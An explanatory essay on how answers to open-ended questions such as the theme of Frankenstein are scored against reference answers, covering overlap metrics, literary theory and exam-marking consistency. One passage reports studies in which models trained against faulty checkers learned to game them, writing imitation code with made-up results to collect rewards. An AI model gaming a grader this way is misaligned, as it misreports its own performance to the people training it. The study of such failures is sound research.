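# Scoring answers to open-ended questions that have no single correct answer

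## How answers are scored against references, and where the theme of a novel does not fit

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Researchers compare language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that every model answers under the same conditions. Many benchmarks store an answer to each question so that marking is quick and consistent. This works well for "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" but much less well for "What is the theme of *Frankenstein*?", because careful readers defend several different answers with evidence from the novel. Many other answers have no support in the novel, so an evaluator has to credit every defensible answer and reject the rest, often with only one stored answer for comparison.

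People ask models questions like this often enough for the problem to matter. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, started from 37,426 short English queries that users had typed to GPT-4. They found 26,070 that allow many good answers and 8,817 that do not, and labelled 22.6% of the open-ended group as analytical or interpretive. Another language model did the sorting, so these figures are rough.

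### How a benchmark item works

Each item in a benchmark pairs a question with a reference answer that people have written or approved. The model under test produces a candidate answer. A scoring rule takes the question, the reference and the candidate and returns a number, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The model's result on the whole benchmark is the average of its item scores, so a model that earns 1 on 150 of 200 items and 0 on the others scores 75%. Reference-based scoring is any method that scores a candidate by its similarity to, or agreement with, one or more reference answers.

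NarrativeQA, a benchmark on novels and film scripts, is a typical case. According to Yan's *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, it contains more than 1,500 stories and 46,765 questions. Annotators wrote the questions and answers from Wikipedia plot summaries alone, while the models had to answer from the full text. Each question has two reference answers, and a model's answer is scored by counting the words and word sequences it shares with them.

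Other benchmarks use graders that judge answers by their meaning. In the Chinese culture test described in *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026), two specialists in Chinese language and literature marked each short answer, and a third settled the grade when they disagreed. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on the Islamic scholarly tradition, uses a model judge, which is a language model instructed to score answers. The judge returns a number between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1, with a short explanation. Both kinds of grader mark answers against a reference, so whoever wrote the reference has already decided much of what counts as right.

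### Why a good answer can differ from the reference

A correct answer most often fails to match its reference because it is worded differently. "Mary Shelley" and "the author was Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" name the same person, but a rule that compares them letter by letter will not match them. The graders of the Chinese culture test accepted an answer that differed from the reference only in wording. Under the grading instructions in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), an alias, an abbreviation, a variant spelling or the same quantity in other units all count as a match.

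An answer can also be more or less detailed than the reference. If the reference for the novel's date of publication is "1818", then "1 January 1818" is better than the reference and "the nineteenth century" is worse, though all three are true. Under the same grading instructions, a more precise answer passes if it is consistent with the reference. But a candidate that gives extra detail can contain the right answer and also something false.

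Some questions can be answered with any members of a set. "Name three European cities" has many correct answers, and a reference of Paris, Rome and Madrid is only a sample of them. One item in the Chinese culture test asked for any three poems about the winter solstice. The reference listed two by Du Fu and one by Bai Juyi, and when a model offered others, the graders checked whether those poems were about the solstice. *IslamicTurathBench* tells the judge to accept any one, or any given number, of the listed answers, which works as long as the list is complete.

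In all these cases, the grader can check a fact, such as whether two names belong to the same person or whether Lisbon is in Europe. The grader has no such fact to look up when a candidate answer gives a different supported reading, which is an interpretation that a careful reader can defend with evidence from the text, whether or not it is the reference answer. This is the only case where the candidate and the reference differ in interpretation, and the only one where the grader has to go back to the book and weigh an argument.

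*From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) argues that in literary practice, agreeing with an interpretation is different from judging it well supported. Its example is a story by Karen Blixen in which an old woman reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the new Jerusalem. One reader may connect the image with her approaching death, while another may find gentle comedy in the thought of her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects the city. Two scholars can prefer different readings, grant that both account for the text, and agree that a third is inconsistent with it. The paper acknowledges that researchers still need to test whether scholars do this reliably enough to serve as a basis for scoring models.

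Existing schemes for sorting answers do not quite have a place for a different reading of a novel. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) compare each answer with the reference and assign it to one of eight classes. Three are fully correct: exact, equivalent (other words, same meaning) and alternative-correct, for which their example is the question about European cities. The lower classes are answers with valid extra detail, partial answers, answers that mix truth with false additions, invalid answers and contradictory ones. A different reading of a novel might belong under alternative-correct, but only a grader who already knows that the reading is defensible would put it there, because it looks invalid when compared with the reference alone. The 8,827 test cases do not help to decide, since they come from OpenBookQA and ARC, which are collections of science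 questions, and MMLU, which covers many subjects but not literature, as Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) point out in *KRISTEVA*.

### What a theme is

A theme is a general claim or concern that a work develops. It differs from the subject, which in *Frankenstein* is a young scientist who makes a living creature, and from the plot, which is the chain of events that follows. A reader can check a statement about the plot by finding the relevant page. Themes are usually implicit, so a reader has to gather details from the text and build an argument on them to name one, which literature teachers call close reading.

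People also state themes at different lengths, from a single concept, such as "ambition", to a claim about it, such as "ambition destroys people". The question "What is the theme of *Frankenstein*?" implies that the book has one theme, but a long novel can develop several at once. Yan notes that questions on broad themes rarely have a single definitive answer. From here on, "interpretive question" means a question about what a text means that can have several supported answers and many unsupported ones.

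### The running example

Suppose that a benchmark contains the question "What is the theme of *Frankenstein*?" with one reference answer, and that four candidates come in.

| | Answer | Relation to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | the danger of unchecked ambition | |
| A | ambition without limits destroys people | the same reading in other words |
| B | creators owe care to what they make | another supported reading |
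| C | the danger of unchecked piracy | wrong, in very similar words |
| D | isolation turns people cruel | a third supported reading |

In the novel, Victor Frankenstein, a student from Geneva, brings a creature to life and runs away from it. Everyone the creature meets rejects it, and it takes revenge by killing those closest to Victor. Victor tells the story to Robert Walton, an explorer whose ship is caught in the Arctic ice.

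Candidate A rests on what Victor says about himself. In chapter 4 he tells Walton to learn from his example "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge", and on his deathbed he advises him to "avoid ambition". But he then adds that "another may succeed" where he failed, and a few days earlier he had shamed Walton's sailors for wanting to turn back. The reference answer is itself an interpretation, and a reader could use the text to argue against it.

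Two scenes are central to B. In chapter 5, Victor rushes out of the room because he cannot bear to look at what he has made. When he meets the creature on the glacier in chapter 10, he admits to feeling for the first time "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were". But at the end he says that his duties to his own species came first. The French philosopher Bruno Latour has argued for B at length. As summarised in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, he holds that Victor's sin was the fright that led him to abandon his creation, and that the usual lesson about hubris is a mistake. In the text of his essay posted by the Architectural League (2014), Latour writes that Victor's crime is that he "abandoned the creature to itself".

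The creature supplies the evidence for D. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," he tells Victor on the glacier, and in chapter 17 he calls his vices "the children of a forced solitude". By then he has killed a child and is asking Victor for a companion, so he has reasons to plead his case. But his account of watching a family through a chink in the wall and growing fond of them partly supports his claim.

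Critics disagree about these readings. An article in Physics World argues that a careful reading of Shelley's story refutes Latour's parental interpretation, and it quotes the line about misery as proof. That seems too quick, because the creature's misery began when his maker ran away, so the line supports B almost as well as D. Both sides can quote real sentences from the book, which is what matters for scoring. Nobody can do that for C, because the novel has no pirates.

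A, B and D are not the only supported readings. Anne K. Mellor reports that the feminist criticism that had dominated discussion of the novel reads it as chiefly about a man who tries "to procreate without a woman". An evaluator who stored A, B and D as extra references would still mark an answer giving this reading wrong.

### The two errors

Any method of scoring the question can reject a supported reading (a false negative), as when a grader marks B or D wrong for not mentioning ambition. It can also accept an unsupported reading (a false positive), as when a rule passes C because four of its five words match the reference.

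Automatic checkers often reject correct answers, even where the right answer is beyond dispute. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of these checkers. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they recognised only 86 to 93% of the right ones on average. On general science questions, the figure was 35 to 58%. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and these had usually been rejected because of language, formatting or notation.

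Better software can fix failures of that kind, but B was rejected for a different reason. A grader who says that B does not match "the danger of unchecked ambition" is right, but matching the reference is the wrong test. Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction for open-ended writing, where the errors include badly specified criteria as well as wrong verdicts.

For measurement, the harm depends on whom the errors hit. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are supported, m the share of supported answers that the grader rejects, and a the share of unsupported answers that it accepts. The model's measured score is then

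p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × a.

Suppose a grader accepts 10% of the unsupported answers from each of two models. The first model gives a supported reading 80% of the time, but its readings vary among ambition, care and isolation, and the grader rejects half of the supported ones. The second gives a supported reading only 60% of the time, nearly always the one about ambition, and the grader rejects just 5% of those. The first model scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%, and the second scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 61%. The first model scores 19 points lower even though it gives supported readings more often, and adding more questions of the same kind will not correct this. If the grader's error rates were the same for both models, the first would score higher, provided that the rate of accepting unsupported answers and the rate of rejecting supported ones added up to less than 1.

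Grading errors matter more in training, where scores are used to change the model as well as measure it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the high-scoring answers more likely. The model can therefore learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied grading errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by deliberately adding them to an otherwise perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker rejected right answers that used a certain formatting mark, the models learned to drop the mark and took longer to reach about the same accuracy as usual.

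Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run, the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", and accuracy stalled at 64.3%. In another, the checker passed any answer containing "python". The model began writing imitation computer code with made-up results, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers.

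Wrongful rejection can do harm in training. A model that loses a reward over the formatting of a correct sum can change the format and keep the sum, but rephrasing B would not recover the reward. The easy way to a higher score is to give up B's reading of the novel and write about ambition instead. Models already tend to give similar answers. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 models write 50 metaphors each about time, most of the answers were variations on "time is a river", and a smaller group described time as a weaver. Training against a single stored reading would probably narrow the range further, though neither team tested that.

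## How far an interpretive question can have a correct answer

Before choosing a way to score answers to "What is the theme of *Frankenstein*?", an evaluator has to decide what an answer can get right or wrong. Critics and philosophers disagree about what makes an interpretation correct, so the evidence an evaluator needs depends on the theory. Some judge an interpretation by what the author meant, others by the words of the book alone, and others by how a particular group of readers has learned to read.

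### What the author meant

The American critic E. D. Hirsch holds the strictest of these views. His *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) defends the "sensible belief that a text means what its author meant" (quoted in an essay in Public Discourse). In *The Aims of Interpretation* (1976), Hirsch explains that the theory depends on separating meaning from significance. Meaning is everything the text expresses, including tone and feeling. Significance is how that meaning relates to something outside the text, such as a later period or a reader's own values. Bruno Latour is discussing significance when he draws a lesson for modern technology from the abandoned creature. His claim that Victor's crime was to abandon the creature is about meaning, and for Hirsch it is right only if Mary Shelley meant it.

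Hirsch's best argument is that people who deny fixed meanings still rely on them. Followers of the philosopher Martin Heidegger sometimes told Hirsch that he had misunderstood Heidegger. He happily conceded this, because the complaint implies that a correct reading exists and that the person complaining has it. He also recalls a theorist who denied that correct interpretation was possible and then told Hirsch that he had misinterpreted the theorist's writings. Evaluators are in much the same position, since marking an answer wrong assumes there is something it can be wrong about.

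*The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* objects that Hirsch treats the author's meaning as an object waiting to be discovered. Hirsch concedes that readers can construe "many disparate complexes of meaning" from one text, that nothing in the text forces them to prefer the author's, and that preferring it is an ethical choice. He also accepts that nobody can be absolutely certain of having recovered what an author intended, but he thinks readers should try and can in principle succeed.

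Even if Hirsch is right in principle, that does not help a grader much. In her introduction to the 1831 edition, Shelley writes that "any human endeavour to mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator" would be frightful, which fits the reference answer and candidate A. The preface to the 1818 first edition states that the book's chief moral concern is to show "the amiableness of domestic affection", which suits B or D better, and it warns readers not to take the hero's opinions for the author's. But Shelley later recalled that her husband Percy had written that preface. A grader who follows Hirsch would fail C, but could use these documents to pass only A, or to pass A, B and D by reasoning that a novelist can mean several things at once.

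### What the words mean

In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), Wimsatt and Beardsley rejected the author's intention as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeds. Wimsatt wrote about twenty years later that they had meant the argument to cover interpretation too. They argued that if a poet did what he set out to do, the poem shows what that was, and the critic needs no other evidence. If he failed, the poem is poor evidence of what he intended, and the critic has to look elsewhere for an intention that never took effect. They also held that a poem belongs to the public because it is made of language, which is public property.

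They therefore sort evidence by where it comes from. Grammar, dictionaries and the literature that dictionaries draw on are public, while letters, journals and reported conversations are private. The special senses that a word had for an author or the author's circle fall between the two, and may or may not have entered the work.

A poem by John Donne shows the difference. The speaker asks his love to part from him quietly, and one line reads "Moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares". A scholar who knew how closely Donne followed the new astronomy took this to be the earth's motion around the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley argue that it is an earthquake. The earth's orbit is smooth and regular, so it fits neither the harm nor the "tear-floods" and "sigh-tempests" earlier in the poem. In the next line, people reckon "what it did and meant", in the past tense, as they would after a quake. Donne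 then contrasts this movement with the "trepidation of the spheres", another shaking motion. His reading of Kepler and Galileo may add an overtone, they say, but it cannot outweigh what the poem's words mean in English.

In "The Intentional Fallacy", Wimsatt and Beardsley argue that a poet cannot settle a question about how to interpret the poem. T. S. Eliot was alive when they wrote, so a reader who wondered whether the mermaids in his "Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock" came from Donne could have asked him. They held that his answer would have had nothing to do with the poem, because "critical inquiries are not settled by consulting the oracle".

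The weakness of this position is that the public meaning of words often leaves too much open. Readers can use it to decide whether a phrase refers to an earthquake or an orbit, but they can't use a dictionary to decide whether a whole novel is chiefly about ambition or neglect. Wimsatt and Beardsley admit that their method may reach no certain conclusion, and that the kinds of evidence shade into one another. *Frankenstein* has examples of both problems. Its first title page quotes Adam's complaint in *Paradise Lost*, "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me man?" Wimsatt and Beardsley judge an author's notes like any other part of a composition, and if epigraphs are treated the same way, this one is good evidence for B. The 1831 introduction is harder to classify, because publishers print it with the novel but it is Shelley's later account of how she came to write the book.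 A grader who worked this way would test A, B and D against the novel, could pass all three, and would not fail B over something in Shelley's letters.

### What a community of readers accepts

In 1971, the critic Stanley Fish left a list of linguists' surnames on a blackboard, drew a frame around it, and told his next class that it was a religious poem of the kind they had been studying. The students interpreted it without difficulty, connecting "Jacobs" with Jacob's ladder and "Rosenbaum", German for "rose tree", with the Virgin Mary. In *How to Recognize a Poem When You See One*, Fish uses the episode to argue that meanings belong to interpretive communities, groups of people who have learned to read in the same way, rather than to fixed texts or independent readers.

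The theory is attractive mainly because it accounts for disagreement. Fish, in *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?*, another chapter of *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980), points out that people who believe in one determinate meaning have to treat disagreement as a failure to see what is plainly there. Fish argues instead that whether critics agree depends on whether they belong to the same community. Criticism of *Frankenstein* fits this fairly well. The reading of the novel as the story of a man who tries to procreate without a woman came from feminist critics, who were asking questions others had not.

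Fish thinks that at any given time some readings are unacceptable. For example, he says that critics would reject a reading of William Faulkner's "A Rose for Emily" as a story about Eskimos, because none of them has a way of reading that would produce it. But he can imagine a discovery about Faulkner that would change this. On that view, C is wrong for now, while A, B and D are right for the communities that read the novel in those ways.

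One objection to Fish's view is that a community can never be mistaken by its own standard. Fish (1976), in *Interpreting the Variorum*, seemed to welcome this, writing that his theory relieved him of "the obligation to be right" and required him only to be interesting. Graders cannot take that attitude. The blackboard episode also supports Fish less than he supposes, because a sceptic can take it as evidence that clever readers will find support for a reading of anything, even a list of names. But Fish is right that the community of readers matters greatly in practice, because whoever picks the expert readers for a benchmark settles much of the answer key before anyone reads an answer. Hershcovich and colleagues accept that communities shape professional judgement but warn that a community's conventions can exclude people. They want benchmarks to document who the experts are and to leave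 the criteria open to challenge.

### One right interpretation or several

The philosopher Michael Krausz named the two sides of this dispute and edited a collection of essays on it, *Is There a Single Right Interpretation?* (2002). Singularists hold that a work has exactly one admissible interpretation, and multiplists hold that some works have more than one. The best evidence for multiplism is that readings like A, B and D survive for generations although their opponents know the book just as well. The best objection is that two readings cannot both be true if they contradict each other, and if they are compatible, a singularist can join them with "and" and call the result the single right interpretation. Multiplists often reply that an interpretation can be reasonable without being true, so two conflicting ones may both be admissible. A multiplist grader would pass A, B and D without having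 to decide between them.

Robert Stecker, an American philosopher of art, argues that there can be one true account of a work and many acceptable interpretations of it, because critics interpret for different purposes. One critic may want to establish what Shelley was doing in the novel, while another looks for whatever makes it most rewarding to read today. When critics aim at truth, their true statements must be consistent, so they could all be combined into one account. Interpretations with other aims are acceptable if they achieve those aims, and several can do so even when they can't be combined.

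Stecker's position is the most useful one for an evaluator because it draws attention to how the question is worded. A novel can warn against ambition and also show what neglect and loneliness do to people, so A, B and D can all be part of one true account. They conflict when the question asks for the chief theme, or when an answer adds that the other readings are mistaken, as Latour does with the usual lesson about hubris. Asking for "one theme that the novel develops" removes that conflict. Stecker's approach is less helpful when two critics have the same purpose and still disagree. Also, nobody has written the complete true account, so graders can't compare an answer with it.

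### What remains checkable

A grader who accepts several readings can still reject many answers. C fails because the plot has no piracy. An answer that has the creature strangling Victor is also wrong, because Victor dies of exhaustion and illness on Walton's ship. Claims about wording are just as easy to check. "Avoid ambition" is in the book, but Victor says it, so an answer that presents it as the narrator's verdict attributes it to the wrong speaker. Period usage also matters. Victor studies "natural philosophy", which meant physical science in 1818, so an answer that attributes his downfall to abstract philosophy is based on a misreading of the phrase.

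Some of these checks depend on the edition. Elizabeth, whom Victor marries, is his cousin in the 1818 text and an adopted orphan in the 1831 text. A benchmark that does not name its edition will mark some true answers wrong.

A reading can pass such checks without being good. "The theme is the beauty of the Alps" rests on accurate observations about the scenery but explains almost nothing else in the book. A supported reading can also be defended with invented evidence, as when a candidate gives B and adds that Victor learns his duty while bringing the creature up, although Victor runs away on the first night. Hershcovich and colleagues would therefore have experts judge separately whether a response contains errors such as made-up evidence, how well it connects accurate evidence to its claim, and how plausible they find the interpretation. Where two readings exclude each other, the experts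 would divide 100% between them according to how likely they think each one is. Readings that can both hold, such as A and B, would get separate ratings, because dividing a total between them would penalise each for the merits of the other.

### How far trained markers agree

Examiners judge how well evidence supports a claim when they mark essays, and data from England show how consistently they do it. Students there take GCSE exams at about 16 and A levels at about 18. In 2018 the exams regulator, Ofqual, published *Marking consistency metrics* by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, which covers the summer 2017 exams. It draws on 453 components, most of them single exam papers, and about 16.4 million marking events.

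Nearly all the data come from seed items, which exam boards use to check their examiners. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some real answers and agree on a "definitive" mark for each. The board then mixes these answers into each examiner's pile, where they typically make up about 5% of the total. The examiner does not know which answers they are and cannot see the definitive marks. If the examiner's mark is too far from the definitive one, the board may offer guidance, retrain the examiner or stop them from marking.

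To turn these differences into grades, Rhead and colleagues began with the mean difference μ and its standard deviation σ, a measure of spread, for each question. For a paper with n questions,

mean difference = μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ

standard deviation = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²),

provided that marking differences on one question are unrelated to those on another. They assumed that the total difference follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and worked out, for every mark, the chance that a script stays in its definitive grade. They then averaged these chances, weighting each mark by the number of candidates who received it.

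Suppose a grade spans ten marks and the total difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. A script in the middle of the grade, five marks from each boundary, receives its definitive grade about 79% of the time. A script one mark above the lower boundary does so only about 59% of the time, though the examiners are just as consistent. The result therefore depends on the width of the grades as well as on the marking.

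Across the 86 qualifications with complete data, the chance of receiving the definitive grade for the whole qualification ranged from 0.52 in an English language and literature qualification to 0.96 in a mathematics one. The chance of receiving either the definitive grade or an adjacent one was above 0.95 in all 86.

Grades were less reliable for single papers than for whole qualifications, because differences between examiners partly cancel out over a long exam. If four essays are each marked out of 25, with independent standard deviations of 2 marks, the total has a standard deviation of 4 marks out of 100, so the spread falls from 8% to 4% of the marks available. From the thresholds that Rhead and colleagues tabulate, the average chance of receiving the definitive grade on a single paper is about 0.88 in mathematics and 0.51 in English literature. One interpretive question in a benchmark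 is more like a single essay than a whole qualification. In the international studies they review, markers gave individual six-mark answers exactly the same mark 46% to 75% of the time, and exam boards in England were broadly within that range.

The definitive mark works like a reference answer and has a similar weakness. Rhead and colleagues acknowledge that more than one mark may be legitimate for a response, but the boards' systems store only one. The probabilities would be higher if the other legitimate marks could also be counted. Rhead and colleagues also note that the definitive mark may be wrong when most examiners settle on a different one.

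Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* (2018) sorts the causes of disagreement into four kinds. Two are errors: failing to follow the procedure and losing concentration. The other two can leave more than one legitimate mark. Examiners may be unsure what to infer from a student's words, which is more common in biology, or exactly what the question is meant to assess, which is more common in English language. More careful marking would reduce the errors but not remove the other two kinds of disagreement.

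In a companion experiment, reported in *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues recruited up to eight examiners for each of 23 papers and had them all mark the same 100 scripts from that paper. Marks varied slightly more than in the live exams, and the same papers tended to be marked consistently or inconsistently in both. The researchers excluded examiners whose marking the principal examiner rated as problematic after comparing a sample with his or her own. According to their table of recruits, this removed 14 of 59 examiners in English literature and none of 24 in mathematics. Some of the 14 may have marked badly, but if others applied a defensible standard that differed from the principal examiner's, excluding them made marking in English literature look more consistent than it is.

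All these figures describe disagreement about the quality of essays, not about what a book means. Two examiners who both accept B as a reading of *Frankenstein* can give an essay on it different marks, and they can give it the same mark when only one of them accepts that reading. The 0.52 figure suggests that an evaluator should not expect expert graders to agree closely on how well someone has argued for a reading, even after training. It does not mean that English examiners disagree about interpretations half the time.

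There seem to be no newer figures of this kind. Dennis Sherwood, a critic of the exam system, complains in *Exam marking consistency* that Ofqual has published the reliability of grades by subject only once, in November 2018. When a member of parliament asked about the adequacy of marking in 2025, the chief regulator's reply cited existing research and gave no new numbers (Ofqual, 2025). Recent figures do exist for requests to have marking reviewed. According to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level*, schools and candidates requested 389,730 GCSE reviews in summer 2025, covering 2.7% of component entries, down from 3.1% a year earlier. These figures depend on who decides to challenge a result, so they cannot replace the seed data.

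### A procedure for sorting questions

An evaluator can find out how open a question is by asking experts on the book. The experts should answer without seeing a reference answer or one another's work, and they should come from more than one school of criticism, for the reason Fish gives. The evaluator then groups the answers by interpretation.

Shared wording is a poor guide to grouping answers. In *Literary Axioms*, a framework for describing the ideas that organise a literary work, Liu (2026) points out that different wording can express a similar claim and identical wording can express claims of different scope. As a reading of *Frankenstein*, "Ambition destroys people" might be about Victor alone or about everyone, and Walton, who turns back and survives, is a problem only for the second version. At least two people should group the answers independently and then compare results.

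Suppose that 20 scholars answer the question about *Frankenstein* and their answers fall into these groups.

| Reading | Scholars |
|---|---|
| Ambition destroys people | 8 |
| Creators owe care to what they make | 5 |
| Isolation makes people cruel | 4 |
| A man tries to procreate without a woman | 1 |
| Oppression breeds revolt | 1 |
| Some knowledge is too dangerous to seek | 1 |

The statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next answer will be of a new kind. The method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of answers. Here that is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%, so another 20 scholars would probably add to the list. If the evaluator counts dangerous knowledge as part of the ambition reading, the estimate drops to 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator groups the answers, and it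 holds only for scholars like those already asked.

For "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?", all 20 scholars would name Mary Shelley and the estimate would be zero. Unanimous answers from so small a sample leave some doubt. If 14% of scholars held another view, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. The evaluator can check authorship against other evidence, but for an interpretive question it would be worth asking more people.

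These counts measure how popular a reading is, and a popular reading can be poorly supported. The evaluator should therefore give each reading, with its evidence, to experts who did not propose it and ask whether a careful reader could defend it from the text. If they say yes to the reading about procreation, it should stay on the list even though only one scholar gave it.

If the evaluator finds one supported reading and no sign of others, a single reference answer is enough. If there are several and new ones have stopped appearing, the evaluator can store them all. If new supported readings keep appearing, as in this example, no list will be complete, and graders will have to judge each answer by its support in the text. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026) describes a similar range in school exams. Some mark schemes specify one correct answer, some award points for particular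 elements, and some have the marker choose the description of quality that best fits the response. Williamson adds that tasks which give students more freedom tend to be harder to mark consistently.

Many questions combine a factual part, which has one answer, with an interpretive part, which has several. It helps to separate the parts before classifying them. For example, "How does Victor's treatment of the creature develop the theme of the novel?" includes a factual question about what Victor does and an interpretive question about what it means.

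## Scoring by overlap with reference answers

Once an evaluator has stored a reference answer, the fastest way to score a candidate is to count the words the two share. A formula that does this is called an overlap metric. It gives the same result every time and takes very little compute, even on thousands of answers. But on the question about *Frankenstein*, it doesn't take the novel into account and ranks the answer about piracy above every defensible one.

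### Exact match and token F1

Exact match gives 1 if the candidate is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. Evaluators usually remove trivial differences first. In *BOS Summary* (2026), for example, the scoring program lowercases both texts, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces. "Danger of unchecked ambition!" would then match the reference, but "the dangers of unchecked ambition" would not, because of the extra "s". Candidates A, B, C and D all score 0.

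Token F1 gives partial credit. A token is roughly a word. If s is the number of tokens that the candidate shares with the reference, then

precision P = s ÷ (tokens in the candidate)

recall R = s ÷ (tokens in the reference)

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

Extra words in the candidate lower precision, and missing ones lower recall. The F1 formula simplifies to twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in the two texts, and the score is 0 when they share no tokens.

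These measures suit questions with short factual answers. *SQuAD* (2016), a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, uses both. One person's answers, scored against other people's, got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches involved inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match gives that pair 0, and F1 gives it 0.67 after the scoring program deletes "the".

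The theme question produces very different results. Counting every word, including "the", the four candidates score as follows against "the danger of unchecked ambition".

| | Answer | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ambition without limits destroys people | ambition | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.2 |
| B | creators owe care to what they make | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | the danger of unchecked piracy | the, danger, of, unchecked | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
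| D | isolation turns people cruel | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only wrong answer gets the highest score by a wide margin. Deleting "the" before scoring would change C's score to 0.75 and A's to 0.22, but would not change the ranking.

Few models would write an answer as artificial as C, but more ordinary answers have the same problem. "The novel's main theme is the danger of unchecked ambition" contains the whole reference but scores 0.67, less than C, because the five extra words halve its precision. "There is no danger in unchecked ambition" contradicts the reference but scores 0.5, more than twice as much as A.

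### Word order, synonyms and similar meanings

Token F1 ignores the order of words. If the reference is "Victor chases the creature", then "the creature chases Victor" gets a perfect score. ROUGE-L, a metric designed for summaries, is stricter. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the formula

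ROUGE-L = LCS(candidate, reference) ÷ (words in the reference).

Many evaluators also divide the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS) by the length of the candidate and combine the two fractions as in F1. In the example about the chase, the LCS is "the creature", so ROUGE-L is 2/4, or 0.5, with or without this step. On the theme question, the scores are again 0.2, 0, 0.8 and 0, because the four words that C shares with the reference are already in the same order.

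METEOR also counts synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of a word as matches, as *Learning to Ask* (2017) explains. It can match "dangers" with "danger". This helps when an answer paraphrases the reference, but B and D make other claims about the novel, and "isolation" is not a synonym for "ambition".

BERTScore compares words by meaning. BERT, an early language model, turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The metric pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. It does this in both directions and combines the two averages as in F1. This should raise A's score, because "without limits" is close in meaning to "unchecked". But four of C's words are identical to the reference's and the fifth is in the same position, so C would probably still come first.

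Human ratings give some idea of how much these refinements help. In *MOCHA*, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) collected human scores from 1 to 5 for 40,000 answers to reading questions. On the answers from NarrativeQA, a benchmark of novels and film scripts, the correlation with the human scores was 0.62 for METEOR, 0.53 for BERTScore and 0.50 for ROUGE-L, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The textbook's claim that BERTScore tracks human judgement better than ROUGE holds for NarrativeQA but not across all six datasets, where BERTScore averaged 0.45 and ROUGE-L 0.50.

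Chen and colleagues also wrote 200 pairs of answers that differ in one important respect. In one pair's scenario, Taylor gives Kendall a promotion, and the question is how to describe Taylor. "Taylor appreciates Kendall" is right and "Kendall appreciates Taylor" is wrong, but both use the same three words, so token F1 gives them the same score. The existing metrics they tested scored the better answer higher in 54% to 66% of pairs, when guessing would get 50%. A model they had trained on the human scores did so in 80%.

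When a good answer shares no words with the reference, as with B and D, F1 is 0. ROUGE-L and METEOR are not much better. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) tested such pairs separately and found that both metrics correlated only very weakly with human judgement.

### Adding more references

The usual remedy is to store several references, score the candidate against each and keep the highest score. Suppose the evaluator adds the reference "creators are responsible for what they make". B shares "creators", "what", "they" and "make" with it. Both texts have seven words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 4/7, or 0.57.

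| | F1 with first reference | F1 with second reference | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second reference corrects B's score but doesn't help D, which needs a third. It doesn't lower C's score either, because the evaluator keeps the highest score across references. An extra reference can therefore never lower a score, but it can raise the score of a wrong answer. For example, "Creators are responsible for what they eat" would now score 0.86.

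Extra references work well when there are few possible answers. An evaluator can cover most correct answers about the author by storing "Mary Shelley", "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" and "Percy Shelley's wife". For a theme, the list has to cover every supported reading in every likely wording. "Victor should have looked after his creature" gives much the same reading as B but shares no words with either reference, so it scores 0. Judging by the invented survey of 20 scholars, a longer list of readings would also be incomplete.

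Two good answers can share few words, even when the question is about a simple story. Xu, Ritchie and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them*, had education specialists write 10,580 questions on 278 fairy tales. For the test stories, a second person answered the questions independently, and the researchers used ROUGE-L to score one human answer against the other. The score was 0.86 for questions about characters and 0.76 for settings, but only 0.53 for feelings and 0.37 for predictions of what would happen next. For instance, when a princess grows horns, "upset", "angry" and "horrified" are all acceptable answers about how she feels, but they have no words in common.

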